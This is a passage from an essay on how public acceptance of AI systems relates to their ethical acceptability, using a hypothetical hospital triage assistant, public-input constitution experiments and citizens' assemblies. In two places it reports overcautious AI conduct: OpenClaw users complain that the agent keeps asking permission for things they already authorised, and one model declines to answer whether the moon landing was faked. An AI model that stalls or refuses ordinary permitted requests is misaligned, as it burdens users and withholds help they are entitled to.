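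With ten people in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Boutrouille and Loup-Escande suggest another explanation, that the software was of little use to most of the operators because they weren't part of the project it was meant for. They still conclude that the redesign improved both practical and social acceptability, although they measured social acceptability only by intention to use. A hospital could make the same mistake by improving the assistant's menus and reporting that nurses now accept computer triage.

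### What people notice when they use AI

Two 2026 studies looked for values in people's everyday use of AI, one using a few detailed diaries and the other using tens of thousands of social media posts.

The 12 researchers who kept diaries for Arzberger and colleagues recorded what they had asked a language model, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. They then worked out in the workshops which value had been at stake.

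One participant asked for advice on handling distress among people in a study. The model suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would make the study less faithful to their lived experience. Another participant asked about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Both answers could pass a test of factual accuracy.

Some participants corrected the model by rewriting their prompts. Others had no interest in learning how, and one reported that going back and forth with the model took longer than drawing the figure by hand would have. Several groups considered it legitimate not to use the model, especially when an answer conflicted with their ethical commitments. A person who uses a model for programming but refuses to use it in research on vulnerable people accepts AI for some purposes and not others, and a count of her queries would not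 show which.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, search the web and send messages. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 and used a language model to find those in which people described their own experience. In another round of automated coding, they identified the value at stake in each post, such as autonomy or privacy, and whether the writer described it as met. This left 73,093 posts about 21 values.

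The value was met in 54.6 percent of the posts. The share was highest, at 77.3 percent, for a group of values that included autonomy, and lowest, at 42.8 percent, for values concerning who can use the agent at all. It varied even more with the outcome that people described:

| What the post was about | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
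| Money and computing resources | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk to data or systems | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Users were often satisfied with what the agent did for them but disliked what running it required. One user discovered they were paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another complained that the agent kept asking permission to do things they had already told it to do. People found oversight easier when they could set a limit in advance, such as requiring their approval before any email went out, or check a record afterwards.

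Some of this contrast arises because hardly anyone posts about supervising an agent unless it annoys them. The figures also count posts rather than people. The coders who checked the language model's labels on 400 posts could see those labels, which may have raised agreement. But the complaints are specific enough to be useful. A hospital should ask nurses how much work it takes to supervise the assistant, as well as whether its rankings are good.

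Many people who complained about OpenClaw kept using it. After repeated failures, they often switched to another underlying model or gave the agent easier tasks. Continued use therefore doesn't rule out serious dissatisfaction, even among people who chose the agent themselves. The posts contain much less information about people affected by someone else's agent. For example, someone who receives an email from a stranger's agent is unlikely to appear in the data.

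### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

Studies of use come too late to shape a system's first version, and most of the people they cover are its users. A developer can instead ask the public which rules a system should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this with a language model at Anthropic, working with the Collective Intelligence Project.

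The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, and told them that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, including "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

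The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. To choose among these, they used software that sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If everyone in group A agrees but only 72 percent of group B does, it scores 0.72, although average agreement is still 86 percent when the groups are the same size. The formula therefore favours statements that both groups like, and a large group can't simply outvote a small one.

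Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the resulting public constitution. In this method, a model judges which of several answers best fits a written principle, and training makes the chosen answers more likely. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

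About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

The two models performed almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who compared them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows it wasn't, while the other model declined to answer.

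These results are evidence against the worry that public input must make a model worse. They don't show that the public's rules were better, because the tests used experts' criteria and none directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

The model trained on the public's rules matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably because of the rules about impartiality. People may want a chatbot not to give political opinions even if it would agree with them, so a developer can't use the public's own views to work out how people want a model to behave.

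Participants agreed on most statements, but many were as uncontroversial as "AI should be respectful". Under the scoring method, a statement that divided the groups had little chance of passing, so the constitution left out many of the questions on which a developer most needs guidance. The method also protects minorities only if the software identifies them as groups. With two groups, a few people with a rare disability could all object to a statement and barely change its score.

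### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In a survey described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular answers instead of general rules. About a third of them lived in the United States. The company had earlier run pilot studies of a similar size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

Participants saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec.

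OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80 percent counts pairs of answers that the model and participants ranked in the same order, random rankings would agree about half the time. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so its agreement with participants may come partly from that data rather than from the Model Spec reflecting their views. Another model might have interpreted the Model Spec differently.

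The company tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

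OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but the company deferred this until it had done more research and product development.

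There is a good argument for the first refusal. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt doesn't see what happens if a campaign sends ten million such messages. OpenAI similarly says that the survey revealed individual preferences but did not necessarily account for wider social effects. This is a limitation of the survey, though. Participants might have changed their minds if someone had explained the risk, but OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them.

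OpenAI has continued this work by publishing CoVal, a dataset that pairs prompts with criteria that participants wrote, to help researchers see which values lie behind disagreements about answers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Citizens' assemblies

Polis users read one another's statements, and OpenAI's participants gave reasons, but neither project required people to answer each other. Both were therefore closer to surveys than to deliberation, in which participants receive information and exchange reasons before they judge.

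A citizens' assembly comes much closer. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and people with a stake in the decision, question them, and discuss it over several days before making recommendations. An assembly on the triage assistant could hear from the engineer who measured its errors, a nurse who uses it and the family of a patient whose emergency it missed.

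This would remove some of the problems with surveys. Members who had imagined a machine that sends people home would learn that a nurse can overrule the ranking. They could also attach conditions, such as a second look for anyone who asks, and find out from a doctor whether these would work.

However, assembly members become less like everyone else as they learn more. If 80 members approve the assistant after four weekends of discussion, the patient in the waiting room still hasn't heard of it. Their approval is valuable evidence of what he would accept if he knew more, but he hasn't accepted the assistant himself. Organisers also choose the speakers and, like a design team, the question, so they can avoid asking whether the hospital should have an assistant at all.

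### Who takes part, and how firm their views are

Participants in these projects differ from the people an AI system affects. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In a March 2023 Pew survey they cite, 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. They also could not balance the sample by race. OpenAI required participants to read English but let them explain their choices in their own language.

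These filters have practical reasons, but a hospital can use generative AI on patients who don't know what it is. Huang and colleagues recommend giving communities with little experience of AI more teaching and more time. That would take more work than a screening question but would include people the filters exclude.

Asking a representative sample of people to choose between answers can't reveal what they disagree about if the answers are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. OpenAI reduced this problem by generating answers with different opinions, although it had to think of the opinions first.

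People's views can also change from one day to the next. Boerstler and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10 to 18 percent of the time, and they tended to do so more often on cases they found difficult.

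Changes of this size matter most near a cut-off. In Anthropic's experiment, a statement with 85 percent agreement in both groups would have scored 0.7225 and just missed the constitution, while 86 percent would have been enough to include it. A hospital that asks residents about its assistant should therefore ask some of them the important questions twice, and treat a narrow majority as a sign that people are undecided.

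### From statements to rules

Someone has to turn what people say into instructions a model can follow, and this can change the meaning. Huang and colleagues turned "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original sets a minimum, which a blunt but polite answer could meet. The instruction ranks answers by how respectful they are, so it could lead the model to prefer a vaguer answer, which people had not asked for.

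They also discarded statements that their method could not implement. One was "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a constitution does not give a model any means of reporting. Discarding it was reasonable as engineering, but the people who suggested it may have cared about it more than about any statement that was kept. Several researchers did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus, which guards against one person's bias but not against assumptions they all share.

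A better check would be to go back to the participants, show them the final rules with a few examples of how the model now behaves, and ask whether this is what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to do something like this to know whether it had interpreted people correctly.

### People who cannot refuse

Employers often decide to introduce a system before asking employees what they think of it. At the electrical cabinet factory, for example, the company wanted a new workstation where an operator and a robot arm would work together, and it involved operators in redesigning the software. They consented to take part, and most were enthusiastic about having a say in changes to their work. Their requests led to clearer menus, better error messages and built-in tutorials.

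Operators also said they were afraid of being replaced, losing their skills and having less freedom to make their own decisions. Improving the menu would not address these fears. Boutrouille and Loup-Escande distinguish their method, in which users supply information and evaluate designs, from participatory design, which puts users at the centre of decisions. An operator could decline to join the project, but refusing would not have stopped the company from building the workstation.

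Bobillier Chaumon contrasts the acceptance an organisation prescribes with the acceptance workers construct themselves. To move from the first to the second, he proposes a protected setting where employees discuss the tool, the rules for using it and their work. Triage nurses might start by discussing a confusing screen and end up discussing the shortage of night staff. This would give the hospital more honest information than a feedback form, but the nurses still could not refuse the assistant if management had ruled out withdrawing it.

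### Cost and software updates

Consulting people carefully is expensive. OpenAI found that having a researcher read people's responses allowed for more creative reasoning but would not scale well to more participants. Automation is cheaper, but OpenAI admits that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate, because people find the automated parts harder to understand. A citizens' assembly costs even more than having a researcher read responses, because organisers have to pay for members' time, travel and meals.

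Arzberger and colleagues warn that asking users to keep correcting a model may shift work onto people who have neither the time nor the desire to do it. They want this work to be optional and limited to high-stakes moments. They also insist that developers remain responsible for harm. Otherwise, a company could blame a nurse for a bad ranking because she had not reported the previous one.

The results may also become outdated. By the time OpenAI published its survey, it had changed how it trained its models to handle unsafe requests, and the answers that participants had ranked no longer reflected its current models' behaviour. After such a change, people's approval of a particular model's behaviour may no longer apply, even if their judgements about a rule still do.

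The hospital would face the same problem if its vendor updated the assistant a month after an assembly had approved it. The hospital could not reconvene the assembly for every software correction. Instead, the members could say which changes would make them reconsider, such as a rise in missed emergencies or the use of new kinds of patient data, and the hospital could check each update for them.

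### Organisers who need not act

None of the participants in these projects could require a developer to act. OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt, and it said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and businesses cannot override.

Anthropic used the public constitution to train a model for research. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said their constitution included one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The experiment had produced 95 ideas, so its effect on this widely used product was real but small.

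Governments also reject or weaken proposals that come out of public deliberation. France's climate assembly brought together 150 citizens in 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he then rejected three of them, and his government weakened others before they reached parliament.

An organiser may have good reasons to refuse a proposal, as OpenAI did with targeted political content, but participants can't judge those reasons unless the organiser publishes them along with the proposals it turned down. A hospital that doesn't publish its nurses' comments can claim their support for almost any decision. OpenAI released its data and described some of its refusals, so outsiders can at least see where it departed from what people wanted.

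## Ways of combining acceptance with expert criteria

A hospital may survey its patients, observe its nurses at work and convene a citizens' assembly, and find that its ethics board disagrees with all of them. It then needs a way to resolve the disagreement. It could use a method of reasoning that revises both sides' views, or a fixed rule, such as a safety limit followed by a vote.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

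The best-known method of this kind is reflective equilibrium, which comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with judgements and looks for principles that fit them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Where the two conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about people and society.

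Suppose the ethics board's principle is that patients in the most danger go first. It then hears about a man with sickle cell disease who waited five hours in severe pain, and judges that this was wrong. This judgement conflicts with the principle, because he was not in the most danger. The board could drop the judgement, but research on how staff assess pain might give it a reason not to. So it changes the principle to count pain as well as danger. But then a man with a painful kidney stone goes ahead of a woman with a deadly infection that causes little pain, which also seems wrong. The board revises the principle again so that pain decides only between patients in similar danger.

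Everything in this process is open to revision. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* (2016) contrasts the method with approaches that derive every verdict from principles nobody may dispute, and mentions assessments that used it, including one of home care supported by telemedicine. The background theories do need some independent support. If the board's only reason for believing that staff underrate pain is that it felt sorry for this man, the theory gives the judgement no extra support.

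Rawls wanted to start only from judgements made by people who are reasonably well informed, calm, and without a stake in the result. A frightened patient in the waiting room fails at least two of these conditions, and a board member employed by the hospital may fail the last one. Applied strictly, the conditions would exclude most of the people whose acceptance is in question. Some philosophers admit any judgement at the start and rely on later adjustments to remove the bad ones. This approach suits the hospital case better, because the patient's stake is also the reason he noticed the problem.

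### Nuclear waste and people who cannot be asked

Taebi uses wide reflective equilibrium to combine acceptance with acceptability. The aim is to find principles for governing the technology that fit both stakeholders' judgements about what they accept and ethical theory. People do not need to share a moral theory for this to work, since they can support the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. But they do have to be willing to reconsider their own views and take other people's seriously.

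Taebi's test case is a proposal for several countries to bury their nuclear waste at one shared site. Sharing benefits future generations because engineers can look for the safest rock in more countries, and there are fewer places where someone might dig into the waste by accident after all records are lost. But the people who would benefit most do not exist yet, so no survey can include them.

The people of the host country might agree to a shared waste site, but Taebi worries that they might do so because they are poor. If acceptance were the only criterion, waste could regularly move from richer countries to poorer ones, where compensation is more persuasive. Ethical theory alone doesn't settle whether to build a shared site either, because justice towards future people favours it and justice between countries counts against it. Taebi suggests that when ethicists can defend several solutions,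 the most defensible one, other things being equal, is the one supported by those who bear the risk.

To find principles that everyone could support, Taebi would ask people in all the countries to answer as if the site were going to be in their own community. Their answers would probably be cautious, but any agreement would be fair to whoever ended up with the waste. Taebi does not discuss the risk that everyone will reject the shared site after imagining living next to it. The waste would then stay at many national sites, which is worse for future generations. It is also much easier to imagine living near the site than to imagine finding it in five thousand years and being unable to read the warning signs.

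The procedure is still hypothetical, and Taebi says it needs empirical testing. He also notes that existing principles, such as the one against placing undue burdens on future generations, mostly guide national waste policies, and that shared sites may need new ones.

### Acceptance that corrects theory, and theory that corrects acceptance

Van de Poel also uses reflective equilibrium to relate acceptance and acceptability, but he treats acceptability as acceptance plus criticism rather than putting the two on separate levels. On his account, as Taebi summarises it, acceptance is already a kind of equilibrium, in which people keep their judgements fixed and fit principles and theories around them. To establish acceptability, they must also question those judgements, using a variety of moral theories.

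For example, nurses might accept an AI triage assistant because they can overrule it, and they think any tool a nurse can overrule is acceptable. Their view is coherent, but someone checking acceptability would ask whether nurses actually overrule the assistant at four in the morning with thirty people waiting. If they hardly ever do, their judgement that the assistant is acceptable loses much of its support.

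The people affected can also correct the experts' principles. Suppose the board defines privacy as keeping patients' data among the staff who treat them. Patients learn this and still object to the assistant reading their psychiatric history, because staff who see it take their chest pain less seriously. The board's definition overlooked what staff do with the information. When people still refuse after a full explanation, that is a good reason to re-examine the principle.

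On Taebi's account, a hospital could have survey researchers collect judgements and philosophers supply theories, and then combine the results. Van de Poel's account fits better with having the same people state their judgements and then examine them, as members of a citizens' assembly can.

### Screening public preferences

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) turn the method into a policymaking procedure. They reject programming driverless cars to do whatever the public prefers, because majorities have often held prejudiced views. They also reject relying on moral theory alone, because theories conflict and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers. Ignoring the public would therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

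One procedure begins with data on what large numbers of people prefer. Researchers screen out preferences that depend on wording, order or mood, and check that the sample represents the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of those who get the diagnosis do so. These may be different groups of women, since those who would continue in any case have less reason to take the test. Citizens' juries can then discuss the remaining preferences. Finally, a group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and laypeople compares those preferences with the main moral theories and recommends a policy, which still has to go through the ordinary democratic process.

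A popular preference that several theories support has a strong claim to become policy. One that most reasonable theories reject drops out, however popular it is. This is roughly how Savulescu and colleagues assess four preferences about whom a car should save:

| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Strict equality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
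| Young over old | For | For, at least if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for very severe disability | Against | Needs more evidence |

The contractualism in the table is Rawls's, which is based on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. In one example, six sailors are in two lifeboats, five in one and one in the other, and a rescuer can reach only one boat. Someone who doesn't know which sailor she is has a 5/6 chance of survival if the rescuer goes to the larger group, and a 1/2 chance if he tosses a coin. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people would save five lives over one, and the other two would toss a coin.

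The results depend on which theories go into the table. Scanlon's contractualism compares individual objections without adding them together, so saving the five is harder to justify under it. The results also depend on how strict the screening is. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine data reliable, partly because respondents' age, sex and politics hardly affected their choices. But when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did, so the preference for saving the young may owe a good deal to the options the Moral Machine offered.

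### Who adjusts, and what happens without agreement

A small group makes the recommendation in this procedure. Savulescu and colleagues think this is unavoidable for complicated technologies, and they tell the group's members to work with the public's intuitions, not their own. The members still decide which theories to consult and how much weight to give each one.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes a hospital with one ventilator, which would give either a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old another twenty years of life. The public strongly prefers to save the younger person. Utilitarianism gives no reason to favor either, since both would gain the same number of years. Savulescu adds the argument that the younger person has had less of a good life and so deserves more. He doesn't present the example as a criticism, and the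 argument may be sound. But a group that can bring in another theory whenever a popular preference has none to support it could justify almost anything. Savulescu admits that it is unclear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way.

*In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* (2018) describes how a health care network that applies a principle inconsistently can restore consistency by changing either its practice or the principle. Institutions are particularly tempted to change the principle. The hospital that promised never to save money by making sick people wait, and then cut its night staff, could become consistent again by withdrawing the promise, which is much cheaper than rehiring the nurses.

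One safeguard is to spread the work among people with different interests. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argue that doctors alone cannot ensure the ethical use of AI, because they do not control how designers build it and may be unable to explain its results to patients. For most medical AI, they favour collaboration between doctors, designers and other stakeholders. They reserve broad public deliberation for systems that would fundamentally change how doctors and patients make decisions together. By that criterion, the triage assistant might not need public deliberation, because nurses never negotiated the order of the queue with patients. This seems too lenient for a system that ranks every patient who arrives.

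Even a well-chosen group may fail to agree. Taebi concedes this, but replies that a failed attempt can still reveal why people disagree. That is useful when the cause is factual. If nurses reject the assistant because they think it misses heart attacks in women, the hospital can check whether it does. If people still disagree about how many missed emergencies a shorter wait is worth, more reflection may not help, and the hospital has to treat patients in the meantime. Keeping the old system is also a decision, and that system misses emergencies too. A hospital that relies on reflective equilibrium therefore needs a fallback rule, preferably one it adopted before anyone knew whom the rule would favour.

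### Recycled water and the question nobody asked

All of these methods can go wrong if people deliberate about the wrong problem. In *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, Moesker and Pesch (2025) used documents and interviews with decision-makers, stakeholders and academics to examine plans in three American cities to turn wastewater into drinking water.

Phoenix approved its water recycling project before deciding how to involve the public, and focused on telling residents that the water was safe and necessary. Scottsdale began almost a decade earlier. It built a demonstration plant, held forums and workshops, and worked with breweries that made beer from the recycled water, but its representatives talked more about benefits than about costs and risks. San Diego cancelled a plan in the 1990s after public resistance. Its later programme involved a much wider range of people, including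 the Surfrider Foundation, an environmental group that pressed for stricter safeguards and could represent the ocean's interests. Future generations and people outside the service area still had little representation.

Moesker and Pesch argue that even ideal participation would not have been enough. Projects like these usually present the problem as a shortage of water, which makes a new source an obvious answer. If the problem is how a dry region uses its water, residents might want to discuss golf courses, citrus farms and leaking pipes. They might also ask what happens to the salty waste from the treatment plants, or whether poorer households can afford the higher bills. Once a city has paid for the plants and pipelines, switching to a different approach becomes more expensive.

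This conclusion rests on an argument about how the problem was framed, not on observation, because none of the three cities ran an ideal process. Defenders of participation can reply that a process isn't ideal if participants aren't allowed to question the problem. That seems right, but the practical advice is still to let people reject the question. Moesker and Pesch describe their study as exploratory and say that no established method yet exists for the kind of ethical participation they recommend.

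The hospital could make the same mistake by asking an assembly to choose between three versions of its triage assistant. Members might reply that the waiting room is full because the hospital has too few night nurses, and that none of the versions will change this.

### Choosing between three versions

Suppose the assembly has had that discussion and the hospital still wants an assistant. It tests three versions and surveys its patients, including those who speak a minority language. All of the figures are invented:

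| Version | Urgent cases missed | Acceptance, all patients | Acceptance, minority-language patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 3.0% | 80% | 70% |
| C | 1.8% | 65% | 35% |

Perhaps B is popular because it shortens most waits, while A is so cautious that it sends many mildly ill people to the front. The hospital could decide by any of four rules:

| Rule | Choice | What the rule assumes |
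|---|---|---|
| Highest patient acceptance | B | Patients understand the risk, and a majority may accept it on everyone's behalf |
| Lowest risk | A | No gain in waiting time or comfort can justify an extra missed emergency |
| At most 2% missed, then highest patient acceptance | C | Experts can say how much risk is too much, and patients should decide among the versions that remain |
| The same limit, plus a veto for any group below 50% | None | One group's refusal outweighs everyone else's approval, and the hospital can manage without all three |

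If the hospital sees 10,000 urgent patients a year, A misses 100 of them, C misses 180 and B misses 300. Patients who accepted B without knowing these numbers gave the hospital little evidence that B is acceptable. But choosing A purely on risk ignores a four-hour wait in pain, which patients may reasonably care about.

When an expert limit is followed by a vote, whoever sets the limit has a great deal of power. A would win with a limit of 1.5 percent, and B with 3 percent. The hospital should therefore set the limit and publish its reasons before it sees which version patients like. The rule also ignores differences below the limit. C misses 80 more urgent patients a year than A, but once both have passed, that difference has no effect on the result.

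The veto protects a group hidden in the average, but it also depends on a cut-off. If the hospital surveyed only 100 minority-language patients, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so A's true acceptance could easily be above 50 percent, though C's 35 percent is too low for that. The veto can also harm patients if it rejects every assistant. If nurses working without one miss 2.5 percent of urgent cases, the hospital will miss 250 a year, including some patients from the group the veto was meant to protect.

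Reflective equilibrium suggests a better use for the veto, which is to make the hospital find out why people refused. Suppose minority-language patients are a tenth of urgent patients, and C misses 5 percent of them because it relies on a typed description of their symptoms. It then misses about 1.44 percent of everyone else:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1.44% ≈ 1.8%

C meets the limit on average but breaks it badly for the people who objected. The board should apply its limit to each group separately, and the vendor should fix the assistant before anyone votes again. If C is instead equally accurate for everyone, the hospital might find that it explained the assistant in only one language. It could then translate the explanation and repeat the survey. If the group still refused, the hospital would have to use its own judgment, rather than a calculation, to decide whether any version was worth imposing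 on them.

### Choice within fixed limits

A hospital can avoid some of these decisions by letting people choose for themselves within limits that experts set. AI developers do something similar when they let users change a model's tone but not its ban on helping to make weapons. A patient could decide whether the assistant may read his psychiatric history. A nurse could decide whether to see the ranking before or after making her own estimate, if the board considers both options safe.

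Letting people choose for themselves works best when they bear the consequences. If patients could set their own priority in the queue, most would choose the highest, and the ranking would no longer distinguish a heart attack from a sprained ankle. Savulescu and colleagues reject individual choice for driverless cars for a similar reason: owners would program their cars to save themselves and their families. They want governments to set the rule, and to use incentives or even compulsion if people refuse to buy cars that follow it. However, Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys suggest that compulsion could put buyers off.

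Letting people choose within limits also leaves designers to decide which options to offer and which to make the default. A patient in pain is unlikely to read a page of options, so he will probably get the default. A menu can offer three ways for the computer to use psychiatric records and still leave out the option most patients want, which may be to have a nurse look at the records first.

### A standing right to challenge

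Contestability means that people can challenge a system while it is in use, and that somebody has to respond. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, want developers to build it into every stage of a system's life. They argue that designers can't list all the relevant moral reasons in advance, even if they consult stakeholders.

A story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates how hard it is for designers to specify what is relevant. A robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, overlooking that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build another robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but this one can't tell which consequences to ignore, and it spends its time establishing that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers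 of a triage assistant might similarly include pulse and blood pressure but never consider that a woman whose ten-year-old son interprets for her may not mention bleeding. They would learn something from her complaint that they had not learned from their tests or their list of principles.

Kuilman and colleagues also require that a challenge be able to change the system. In the hospital, this means having two procedures. A patient who thinks the assistant has ranked him too low needs a nurse to look at him within minutes. A patient who thinks the assistant treats people like her unfairly needs a panel that can examine the records and order the hospital to alter the software or switch it off. If the hospital offers only the nurse's check, it may correct the same mistake every night without fixing the cause.

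The right to a second look helps only the patients who use it. If a third of the 180 urgent patients whom version C misses each year ask for one, and the nurse recognises every emergency, the hospital still misses 120. Patients often won't ask because they are too ill, don't speak the language or have learned not to make a fuss, so the hospital should also review a random sample of cases in which nobody asked.

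Challenges also take up nurses' time, and moving one patient up the list moves another down. If the hospital rewards persistence, confident patients will be seen before sicker ones, so the nurse has to judge the patient's condition and ignore how forcefully he argues. The panel needs members from outside the hospital, because a hospital that has paid for the software has a reason to conclude that it works.

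Letting people contest an AI system's decisions works much better for errors that can be corrected. A benefits office can later pay someone whose claim its software wrongly rejected. But a patient whose heart attack is missed may die before they can complain, so a hospital still needs to set a limit on missed emergencies before it starts using the system.
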